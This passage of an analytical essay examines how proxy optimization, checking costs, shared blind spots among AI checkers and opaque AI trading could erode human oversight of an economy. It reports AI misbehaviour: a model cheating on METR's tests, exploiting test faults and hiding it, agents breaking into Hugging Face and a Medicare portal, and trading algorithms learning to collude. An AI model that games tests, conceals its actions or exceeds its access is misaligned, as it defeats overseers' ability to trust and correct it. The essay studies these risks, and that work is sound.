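A perfectly accurate proxy can also do harm if it leaves out something that competes for the same resources. Suppose a town has 100 workers, of whom *a* repair roads and *b* maintain sewers. Its welfare is √a + √b, so each extra worker on a job adds less than the one before. The town measures only the roads.

| Workers on roads | Workers on sewers | Measured part (√a) | Welfare (√a + √b) |
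|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

If the town starts with only 10 workers on the roads, raising the road figure also raises welfare until workers are split evenly between roads and sewers. Beyond that point, a manager who maximizes the road figure raises it from 7.1 to 10, a gain of 41%, while welfare falls from 14.1 to 10, a loss of 29%. Moving the last sewer worker to the roads adds 0.05 to the road figure but reduces the sewers' contribution to welfare by 1.0.

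The harm depends largely on how hard the manager pursues the target. A manager who stopped at 60 road workers would reduce welfare by only about half a percent. Towns can live with crude targets partly because the people pursuing them get tired, feel ashamed or have other things to do. An AI system that pursued the target all the way to 100 would make the same measure a bad one.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) generalizes this case to any number of things that people care about. If a system's objective omits some of them and its optimization converges, every omitted thing ends at its lowest possible level. The paper illustrates the wider problem with a content recommendation service whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but can include only two of them in the objective. Whichever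 two the designer picks, overall value eventually falls below where it started.

The loss can grow without limit if two conditions hold. Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or bad, and at least one thing the target omits must be able to fall low enough. The town does not meet the second condition because it cannot have fewer than zero sewer workers, so its welfare cannot drop below 10 even when all its workers are on the roads.

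Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found a solution, which amounts to a mathematical version of people repairing their proxies. At regular intervals, people observe the world and reset the system's target to whatever would then add the most welfare per unit of resources. With 60 workers on roads and 40 on sewers, one more sewer worker adds about 0.08 to welfare and one more road worker about 0.06, so the council would switch the target to sewers. Welfare improves if people keep doing this, provided the system wastes nothing, leaves people free to change its target, and changes the world slowly compared with how fast they react.

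The model's conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that people can see everything they care about, including whatever the target omits. A council that never inspected its sewers would not know when to switch, however quickly it could react. People who want to steer by proxies therefore need some other way to see what the proxies leave out.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that the same problem arises with human workers. If a job has several parts and an employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured parts draw effort away from the rest. Paying teachers by test results, for instance, might lead them to neglect their students' curiosity and good character. An employer may do better to pay a flat wage and rely on the worker's own sense of the job. This is harder with an AI system trained to raise a score, because the score shaped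 its behaviour.

A related problem arises when a measure rewards a means as well as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight reward for the means can cause severe misalignment. In a simplified version, a system receives a reward of 100 for reaching its real goal but must then wait 50 periods to try again, so it averages about 2 a period. If it can receive 5 a period for holding the means, it will hold them forever instead of pursuing the goal. Economic targets are open to this mistake because money and output are mostly means. For example, an AI treasurer given a small bonus for holding cash might never spend any.

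### Objections to Christiano's account

In December 2019 a critic on LessWrong, the forum where Christiano's essay had appeared, objected that earlier tools for optimization had not led people astray in this way. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex method, which finds the best solution to a large class of planning problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he gave up on planning his diet this way. The critic argued that people usually try a new method on everything and quickly notice where it fails.

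Defenders of the account reply that Dantzig's method only gave advice, whereas AI agents act, and that no earlier tool ran most of an economy. Dantzig was also unusually well placed to notice a bad answer, because he meant to follow the diet himself and would have had to drink the vinegar. His example is more reassuring about products whose buyers soon discover whether they work than about a pension fund or a sewer, where the person who chose the target may have retired before anyone learns that it was a bad one.

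The same critic asked why the gap between measurable and unmeasurable goals should matter more than other uneven progress. AI might also advance faster in fields with plenty of data than in those without. Christiano concedes in the discussion that AI need not have a comparative advantage in measurable goals. He was describing machine learning, which largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works. Another reason to single out this gap is that people notice when a system that lacks data makes wrong forecasts, but no figure gets worse when a system neglects something nobody measures.

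Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, doubted that an economy could go on looking healthy for long while people slowly lost control of it. He argued that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it at once to build better-aligned AI and undo harms such as the manipulation of social media users for clicks. If they could no longer do this, they would soon lose almost all control.

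One reply was that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to improve alignment, so the plan works best if people can check the answers. But if people can check those answers, they can probably supervise the systems anyway. Shulman's point therefore depends largely on how hard the answers are to check. Christiano accepts that the period he describes could be brief, and says he focused on it because he thinks it is the last point at which people could prevent the disaster. If he is right, Shulman's objection makes a long, quiet decline less likely but does not reduce the danger. A shorter period would also leave less time for problems to show up in official statistics, which are slow to appear.

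Others in the field think AI could make institutions easier to understand. In a comment on *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020), the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that people can inspect a machine-learning system far more closely than a human brain. He also expects AI systems to work in separate roles and communicate in ordinary language, much as office workers do. A sceptic answered that a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, while it is hard to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post. Shah's argument is strongest if AI systems replace workers one at a time. If a single system replaces a whole department, the memos and meetings between its staff disappear, and Shah agrees that the system would probably be harder to understand than the institution it replaced.

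Even if some people realised the figures were misleading, they might struggle to convince anyone else. Clarke notes that someone who thinks things are going well can point to life satisfaction, health statistics and GDP, all of which will look good if AI systems are working to improve them, while someone who disagrees may have only a vague sense that life could be better. Clarke also lists reasons people might not act even if they agreed, including competition between firms and dependence on the AI systems.

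### The argument from economics

Economists have long studied how an agent, who does work for someone else, can profit from what the principal, who delegates the work, cannot see. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson considered how this research applies to AI in a 2020 post, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* The research seems reassuring. In a standard model, an agent who knows more than the principal collects a rent, which is pay beyond what the job would otherwise require. The principal still benefits, or would not have hired the agent. People hire surgeons and tax lawyers whose work they cannot judge, and they usually benefit. A smarter agent does not necessarily collect a larger rent, and competition between agents can limit rents.

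This reassurance depends on the models' assumptions, which are usually that the principal knows what the agent might do, can observe some result that bears on what the principal wants, and can enforce a contract or walk away. In Christiano's account, people gradually lose all three. If the results can be manipulated, a principal might pay a growing rent and still believe it was getting a good deal.

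Human contracts also work partly because of unwritten norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that gaps in an AI system's objective are as fundamental as gaps in a contract, and are not merely the result of poor engineering. People fill many of the gaps in their contracts by considering what their community thinks is wrong. For example, a mover whose contract covers only speed will still walk around a cat in his path. An AI system would need a technical equivalent of that restraint, so evidence about surgeons and tax lawyers applies to AI only if someone builds one. The economic literature makes unlimited losses look less inevitable, but it cannot rule them out for agents unlike the ones it describes.

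### When the test score depends on the cheating

The critic on LessWrong also objected that machine learning was already widely used in 2019 and that nothing like Christiano's account had begun to happen. Supporters could point to social media. Clarke cites a claim by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that algorithms rewarded for clicks push users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. But people disagreed about how far the algorithms were responsible.

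The evidence that capable AI systems will game a score is now much stronger. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software set-up. The model exploited faults in the test software, extracted answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

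METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a full day. The estimate depends on what METR does with the attempts in which the model cheated, as figures reported by Research & Development World show:

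| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success rewards the cheating. Discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which reveal the most about a capable model. A statistician who suspected some firms of faking their accounts would face much the same choice, and excluding those firms might remove the largest ones from the data.

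The result shows that a capable system can spoil the measure its testers rely on, but not that an economy run by such systems would become opaque. METR caught the cheating and published a warning, so people reading the score knew they could not trust it, whereas in Christiano's account people go on trusting their figures. METR's figures also don't measure how much cheating went undetected, and results from one model can't establish a trend.

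An economy also has more defences against deception than a coding test. A model might fool the program that scores a test, but customers complain when a firm's software crashes. Tax offices, lenders, insurers and competitors also keep their own records of the firm, so a system that faked profits would have to make those records agree to deceive them all. These defences are weaker against harms that take decades to appear or that fall on people who aren't customers. They also weaken if customers, lenders and tax offices all rely on similar AI systems for their checks.

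## Can people check what machines produce?

Customers, lenders and tax offices can catch a firm that fakes its results only if somebody has time to check, and people's time does not get cheaper as machines improve. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy with this problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. In the model, the cost of producing work falls steadily, the cost of checking it does not fall as much, and firms release much of it unchecked.

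### The cost of producing and the cost of checking

The model ranks every task by its difficulty *i*, from 0 to 1. In its simplest version,

cost to automate = i / K

where K combines computing power with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. When K doubles, every task costs half as much to automate. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it for less than a person's wage.

Checking has a different formula:

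cost to verify = w × t / S

Here *w* is an expert's hourly wage, *t* is the number of hours before anyone can tell whether the work is sound, and *S* is the expert's experience. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has 4 units of experience. A program whose faults show up within two hours costs $100 × 2/4 = $50 to verify. An investment plan that nobody can judge for a working year, about 2,000 hours, costs $50,000 to verify. A firm willing to spend $500 on a check would verify the program but not the plan.

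Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay in the 2,000 hours, not just the time the expert spends reading the plan, because whoever vouches for the plan stays responsible until the results are in. This choice is debatable. The cost need not rise in proportion to the delay, because a reviewer can vouch for many plans at once and an insurer can spread the risk across them. The model's most pessimistic conclusions are about work that takes a long time to show results, and they depend heavily on this formula.

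The two costs sort tasks into four groups:

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Costly to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If AI can do 60 out of 100 tasks and people can afford to check 50, the gap is 10 points. But the gap can understate the danger. If AI can do only 40 of the 50 checkable tasks, machines will do 20 tasks that nobody checks. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the gap equals the unchecked share once AI can do everything. With all 100 tasks automated and 50 checkable, both are 50%.

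### Why firms release unchecked work

Suppose an AI agent saves a firm $100 on each job, but one job in 100 contains a fault that causes a $20,000 loss. That is an average loss of $200 a job, and a $60 check on each job would catch the faults. A firm that pays for all the losses makes $40 a job by checking and loses $100 a job by not checking, so it checks. A firm that pays for only a tenth of them skips the check, because it makes $80 a job without it and $40 with it. Other people then lose an average of $180 a job, and the economy as a whole is $100 a job worse off.

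Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a deal an externality. Catalini and colleagues name this one the "Trojan Horse" externality, because the faulty work looks like good work when it arrives. They measure it as

(1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

where L is the amount of work agents do, *s* is the share that people verify and τ is alignment, the degree to which the agents do what people intended. If agents do 1,000 jobs, people verify 600 of them and alignment is 90%, then 400 × 0.1 = 40 jobs quietly miss their purpose. If firms double the number of jobs but still verify only 600, the figure rises to 140.

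Even a scrupulous firm may check too little. Checking produces tools and lessons that other firms can use for free, so the firm that pays for them gets only part of the benefit. Buyers also won't pay extra for checked work if they can't tell it from unchecked work, and the cheaper unchecked work then drives checked work out of the market.

If this continues in the model, it leads to a hollow economy, in which measured output rises sharply while people lose control of it and get less of what they wanted. Agents use up money and computing power to hit their targets, much as in Christiano's account. The alternative is an augmented economy, in which people's ability to check grows along with AI and firms release only as much as somebody can verify and insure.

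The dividing line is the point at which an extra agent takes more from the economy than it adds. Suppose a verified job adds as much value as a misaligned, unverified job destroys. If people verify a fifth of the work, an extra agent does net harm once alignment falls below 75%, but if they verify at least half, it never does. The calculation assigns no value to good work that nobody verified. A correct tax return is useful even if nobody checks it, so the model exaggerates how easily an economy becomes hollow.

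### Losing the people who can check

Experience matters in the model because it makes checking cheaper, and people mostly acquire it by doing routine work. In the simplified version, experience settles at

S = (routine work + simulated practice) / d

where *d* is the rate at which experience fades or retires. If people spend 0.4 of their time on routine work and lose a tenth of their experience each year, S is 4, as in the example above. If AI then takes over three-quarters of the routine work, S eventually falls to 1 and every check costs four times as much. The $50 check on the program becomes a $200 check, and a check that used to cost $150 now exceeds the firm's $500 limit.

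The firm saves on junior wages immediately, but about half of the loss of experience takes seven years to appear. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". As evidence, they cite research by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. Employment held steady or grew where AI helped workers rather than replacing them. This is evidence that firms are hiring fewer beginners, though that may have other causes. It is too early to tell from this whether the experts of the 2030s will be worse at checking.

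The equation also assumes that people learn nothing from checking, which is too pessimistic for at least some work. Programmers review one another's code partly to pass on knowledge, and a junior programmer who spends her days finding an AI system's mistakes will presumably learn something from doing so.

Existing experts face their own problem, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". When a radiologist corrects an AI system's reading of a scan, the correction becomes training data that makes the system less dependent on her. She could refuse, but another radiologist would probably take the fee. Each expert therefore gains by selling corrections, even though they make the whole profession cheaper to replace.

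### What could close the gap

Catalini and colleagues describe three forces that could keep the economy from becoming hollow. Better tools could summarize what agents did so that an expert can understand it quickly, backed by records that nobody can secretly alter. The economist Markus Brunnermeier doubts that explanation will always work. Simulations could give juniors the practice they no longer get at work. In the example, raising simulated practice from zero to 0.3 would bring experience back to 4. Developers could also design agents to fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody is supervising them, which would reduce the damage without narrowing the gap.

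Catalini and colleagues point out that if a simulator reproduces a task perfectly, an AI system can use it to learn the task too. Practice in a simulator can therefore bring people up to the edge of current knowledge but not past it.

Governments could also make firms pay for more of the harm they cause. The firm whose check costs $60 would start checking once it bore 30% of the losses it caused. Compulsory insurance would work similarly if insurers can estimate the risk.

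There are many ways to make checking faster, so treating the time it takes as constant is misleading. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release from Catalini's business school, describes the time a person needs to check work as "fixed by biology". In the paper, only the number of hours in a day is fixed, and tools and training change how much an expert can check in an hour.

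### What the model proves

The paper's four formal results follow in a few lines from its equations:

- As computing power grows without limit, AI can do every task for less than a person's wage.
- If AI displaces routine work and nothing replaces the lost practice, experience and the checkable share of work both fall or at best stay the same.
- Alignment settles at a level that rises with human oversight and falls as the gap widens.
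- Larger checking budgets, more practice and better tools all narrow the gap or leave it unchanged.

The model takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given. It also assumes that people do less routine work as AI improves, and that alignment decays whenever the gap is open. Catalini and colleagues do not estimate any of these equations or inputs from data. They only sketch how markets tip into a hollow economy, and promise the full mathematics in a later version.

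Changing one of these inputs can reverse the conclusion. If AI drives down experts' wages, checking becomes cheaper and the gap narrows. Catalini and colleagues expect the opposite for the best experts, whose pay may rise faster than their efficiency. If an expert with twice the experience works twice as fast but charges three times as much, each check costs 50% more. Either outcome is possible, so the model shows what to measure but not whether the gap will widen.

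### Evidence from software

Programming is an unusually good field for studying whether people can check machines' work, because programmers keep records of who checked what. A programmer submits each change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it is merged into the shared code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They reached the target after ten months, and the way they checked code changed along the way:

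| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The first row shows a 2.09-fold increase. Because the company also had more developers, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. A year later, there were 310 pull requests for each of those 100, and about 99 had no human review, a ninefold increase. The number with a written human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, so people did not check less in total, but their reviewing grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, and the company let AI reviewers cover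 the difference.

He and colleagues checked whether developers had gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the typical pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines. They are less sure how much of the increase in output AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it. Their more cautious estimate is that AI raised a developer's own output by 46%. The company gave its staff unlimited AI budgets, so most firms would probably see a smaller effect.

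Human review is patchy on public projects too. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, receive no review, and that AI agents write most of the reviews that do appear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller gap in AI developers' public code, where people typically reviewed AI-written changes about 8 percentage points less often than other changes. The difference vanished after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. AI-written code may also take people longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review.

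A broader study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), measured how much of the extra code reached users. It combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use, and compared developers who adopted each kind of tool with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Yet developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan's summary. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but app use did not increase.

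Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the parts of the job that people still do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. If the two count equally in a standard production formula with that elasticity, a 180% increase in AI effort with no change in human effort raises output by about 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%.

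This fits a human bottleneck, but the bottleneck may not be checking. People also have to decide what to build, agree on a design and find customers. If people already have all the apps they want, extra releases won't raise usage, even if somebody checks them carefully.

### Do flat revert rates count against the model?

The company that He and colleagues studied released many more code changes without human review, yet the share of changes that programmers later undid fell slightly. Developers also did not open more bug fixes than new features in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. These figures should have worsened if the unreviewed work had been full of obvious faults, so they are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

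Reverts are weaker evidence about hidden harm, because a programmer reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault, and fewer people were looking. Catalini and colleagues worry about code that passes every test but contains a security weakness that goes unnoticed until something triggers it, perhaps years later. He et al., who measured the reverts, warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The share of changes reverted can also stay flat while the number of reverts grows. Reverts per developer rose by about 40%, but total output per developer rose faster.

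But if bad figures count as evidence for the model and good figures are assumed to hide problems, no figures could show that the model is wrong. Experts could test it better by examining a random sample of the unreviewed changes, large enough to catch rare faults, and comparing it with a sample from before the company adopted AI. If the new code were no worse after several years, the model would be wrong about this kind of work.

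Software is also where the model predicts the least trouble, because most faults show up quickly. We could therefore infer little about a pension fund from good results in software. A less worrying explanation for the flat revert rate is that the AI reviewers worked well.

### Letting AI do the checking

If AI can both produce and check work, checking gets cheaper too and may never fall behind production. There is good reason to expect this in some fields, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication.

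Formal proofs exploit this difference most fully. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a language precise enough for a small, simple program to confirm that every step follows from the ones before. The result doesn't depend on how clever the author was, how persuasive the writing is, or whether anyone understands the proof. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use AI in such cases. They also mention protein structures, which scientists can check without knowing how a machine predicted them.

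Most of the economy has nothing comparable to formal proof, and a proof covers only the requirements somebody wrote down. A programmer might prove that a payroll system pays every worker the hourly rate times the hours worked, but the system could still break the law because the requirements left out overtime pay.

AI reviewers are useful even without formal proofs, especially when they find something wrong. A reviewer that reports a bug can supply an input that crashes the program, and a person can try it in seconds. People can therefore accept that report without trusting the reviewer, but they need some other reason to believe a report that the program has no bugs, because it comes with no such test.

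### When checkers share a blind spot

A firm might ask several AI systems to check a piece of work and trust the result if they all report no problems. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the systems make the same mistakes.

Suppose five checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all five will miss the same fault once in 100,000 (0.1⁵). But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot common to all five, that blind spot covers 5% of faults, so all five will miss about one fault in 20. Adding a hundred more checkers with the same blind spot would hardly help. Testing each checker separately would not reveal the problem, because each still catches 90% of faults.

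Even so, the five checkers together miss half as many faults as one would alone. They do harm only if people trust them too much, for example if a firm that believes the one-in-100,000 figure dismisses its human reviewers or takes on more dangerous work. Catalini and colleagues expect this false confidence. In their model, alignment decays much faster when AI does the checking, but they assume the size of this effect rather than measuring it.

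Several studies have measured how similar language models' mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

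Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. If that continues, buying a checker from a rival developer will offer less protection as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also had some models mark the others' answers. A marking model accepted wrong answers whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

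The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The example of the five checkers depends on how often checkers are wrong together, so the figure can't be used directly there. Models would also be expected to agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others, and people fall for them too. The figure therefore doesn't show whether AI checkers share more mistakes than human checkers do.

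*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) fits the example better because it reports how 15 models did as a group. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 60. If each model had been right only half the time and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on about one question in 33,000. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found a similar rate, with all 37 of its models wrong on 160 of more than 12,000 questions. A few of those may have been errors in the answer key.

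On Colombian law, a majority vote among the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so their mistakes did not cancel out.

A firm could make better use of a panel of AI checkers by sending every answer they disagree on to a person. In the same results, the majority was wrong on 15.7% of questions, but at least one model was right in about nine-tenths of those cases, so this would catch most of the majority's mistakes. The time saved would depend on how often the models also disagreed when the majority was right. The method would miss the one question in 60 that every model got wrong, unless their wrong answers differed.

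### How long it takes to notice

People need a different kind of check, such as a physical measurement or a complaint from someone harmed, to catch faults that every AI system misses. Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long that can take.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, four days after the disclosure.

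The other incident took much longer to surface. On 18 June, an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This came to light in August, and the Australian government received a report on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access.

Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay. Both also come from computer security, where organizations employ people to look for intruders. A badly designed pension or a slowly contaminated water supply might have nobody checking it, and its victims might not know for years that they had anything to report. Any list of known incidents also leaves out those nobody has noticed yet, so the average delay on the list is probably shorter than the true average.

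## Would market prices still inform people?

People can learn something about an economy from its prices without surveys, audits or expert reviews. If a tin mine floods, the price of tin can rise within minutes, and manufacturers who have never heard of the mine then use less tin. By comparison, a report of the Medicare access took twelve weeks to reach the Australian government.

The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gives the classic account of how prices inform people. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who know their own circumstances. A shipper knows which vessels will sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. No central authority could collect all this knowledge, and statistics leave it out because statisticians must combine things that differ in location and quality. But when these people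 buy and sell, what they know affects prices.

In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, either because somebody found a new use for it or because a source of supply disappeared. Its users see a higher price and economize. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Hayek thought it significant that hardly any of these people need to know why tin became scarce. He compared them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

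Some people need to know why a price has changed. If the price of tin rises because of a new use, a country that mines tin can expect to get richer, but if it rises because the country's largest mine has flooded, the country may get poorer. When long-term interest rates rise, a central bank wants to know whether investors expect more growth or more inflation. To find out, it has to work backwards from the price to what the traders knew.

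### Asymmetric understanding

The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that AI could make this impossible. He wrote the paper for the annual gathering of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August. His argument depends on a definition of understanding in which people understand something, relative to a question, if learning more about its deeper workings would not change their answer.

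More precisely, a question specifies a quantity *a*, the changes in circumstances *i* under which the answer must hold, and a tolerance ε. A model *M* provides understanding if, for every correct but more detailed model *M′* and every such change,

|a(M, i) − a(M′, i)| ≤ ε

Suppose a simple model predicts that a farm's sales will grow from 100 to 102, and a more detailed model that includes salty groundwater predicts 101. The simple model fails if the allowed difference is 0.5. If the allowed difference is 2, it passes for that year but will fail later if the salt keeps building up. A better model can show that people did not understand something, but they can never be certain that no such model exists.

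This kind of understanding can require little knowledge of how something works. Aspirin, for example, went on sale in 1899, but scientists did not work out how it acts on the body until 1971. The discovery did not change how doctors prescribed it, so they had already understood the drug well enough to prescribe it. Its effects were stable, and it could not change its behaviour to mislead the people testing it.

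Understanding is asymmetric when one party understands how the other will respond, but the other's best model of the first party is systematically wrong. This differs from asymmetric information, which economists have studied for decades. A used-car seller may know that the gearbox is failing when the buyer does not, but the buyer knows what a gearbox is and can ask about it, hire a mechanic or demand a guarantee. If the two had asymmetric understanding instead, the buyer would not know what to ask.

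Brunnermeier's main example is a game of Go from March 2016, in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Commentators initially took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Both players could see the whole board, so AlphaGo's advantage came from evaluating the position better, not from private information.

The commentators later worked out why the move was good, which ended the asymmetry in understanding. Brunnermeier therefore treats the lack of an explanation as necessary but not sufficient for asymmetric understanding. A program that trades erratically may baffle everyone even though it understands nothing. Two AI traders that cannot predict each other also lack asymmetric understanding, though they could still make prices hard for people to interpret.

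### A price nobody can read

Suppose traders receive some news about a company, and the share price moves by

price change = weight × news

where the weight depends on how the traders turn information into orders. If the price rises by 2 and people know that the weight is 2, they can work out that the news was 1. If the weight could be anywhere from 0.5 to 4, the news could have been anything from 4 down to 0.5. The price is just as visible as before, but the largest possible value of the news is now eight times the smallest.

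Brunnermeier expects this to happen if AI systems that people can't interpret do most of the trading. More systems would make the problem worse, because each one adapts to the others. The market would be opaque in the same way as the fishing port whose catch shrank for unknown reasons.

Central banks would have a further problem, because the prices they study include investors' guesses about what the central bank will do. Suppose long-term interest rates rise by 0.5 percentage points. If the bank knows that 0.3 points came from those guesses, it can attribute the other 0.2 to news about the economy, but it can't separate the two without knowing how AI traders react to its speeches.

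But people could sometimes learn the weight without understanding the traders. If a company's share price rose by about 2 before each of its last 20 announcements, and the news was about 1 each time, the weight is probably 2. Doctors learned to use aspirin in a similar way, by observing its effects before they knew how it worked. The method fails only if the weight changes in ways that people can't predict.

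One reason the weight might change is that AI traders respond to policy, which is the problem behind the Lucas critique. Economists usually address this problem by modeling what people want, which tends to change less than what they do. For example, workers care about what their wages will buy, so an economist could predict that they would demand higher wages once they expected inflation.

Brunnermeier says that the critique applies to AI agents in two ways. They could adapt to an announced policy faster and more thoroughly than people do, so estimated relationships would break down sooner. The usual remedy would also fail, because it depends on knowing what the agents are trying to achieve, and economists could not work that out. Suppose developers train a trading system to earn the best return for the risk, using data from decades of falling interest rates. Long-term bonds almost always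 paid off in those years, so the system might learn to hold bonds as a goal in itself. When rates rose, an economist who assumed that the system was still seeking returns would wrongly expect it to sell them.

As a partial remedy, economists could run a copy of the system on simulated data in which rates rise, which they can't do with a human fund manager's mind. Brunnermeier accepts that such tests are useful, but warns that the results might not hold for the next version of the system or under a different policy.

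Competition could also keep the weight stable, even if traders reason strangely. If a unit of news makes a share worth $2 more and the price has risen by only $0.50, anyone who knows the news can profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Brunnermeier doubts that human traders would do this reliably in a market full of AI. People are reluctant to bet against a price move they can't explain, because the price may move further in the wrong direction before it corrects. AI traders might not share this reluctance, but they would correct the price only if they competed with one another.

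### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

In an influential early study published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and co-authors had simple learning algorithms set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, even though nobody had told them to and they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the others' responses made the cut unprofitable.

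Collusion is harder in a financial market, where traders can't see exactly what their rivals are doing. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether algorithms could still collude there. A simplified version of the market in their paper shows why collusion makes prices less informative. Suppose two traders learn that a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Each share that either trader orders raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

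| | Shares ordered | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 each | $8 | $16 each |
| Both collude | 3 each | $6 | $18 each |
| One breaks ranks | 4.5 and 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

Traders who collude earn more by ordering less, which hides more of what they know. The price rises by $6, half of the $12, instead of by two-thirds. Someone who sees that rise and assumes the traders are competing will conclude that the share is worth $9 more, when it is actually worth $12 more. The error grows with the number of traders. Nine traders would raise the price by $10.80 if they competed, but still by only $6 if they colluded.

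In the full simulation, two algorithms receive the asset's value as an input. Other traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. The algorithms use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running score of how well each action has worked in each situation. They usually choose the action with the best score but sometimes try another at random. The only history they can use is the previous period's price and value.

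The algorithms learned two ways to earn more than competition would allow. In one, which worked when random trading was light, they could detect from the price if something had gone wrong. A large enough price surprise led both algorithms to trade aggressively, which cut their profits, so ordering too much was unprofitable. Dou and colleagues describe this as collusion driven by "artificial intelligence".

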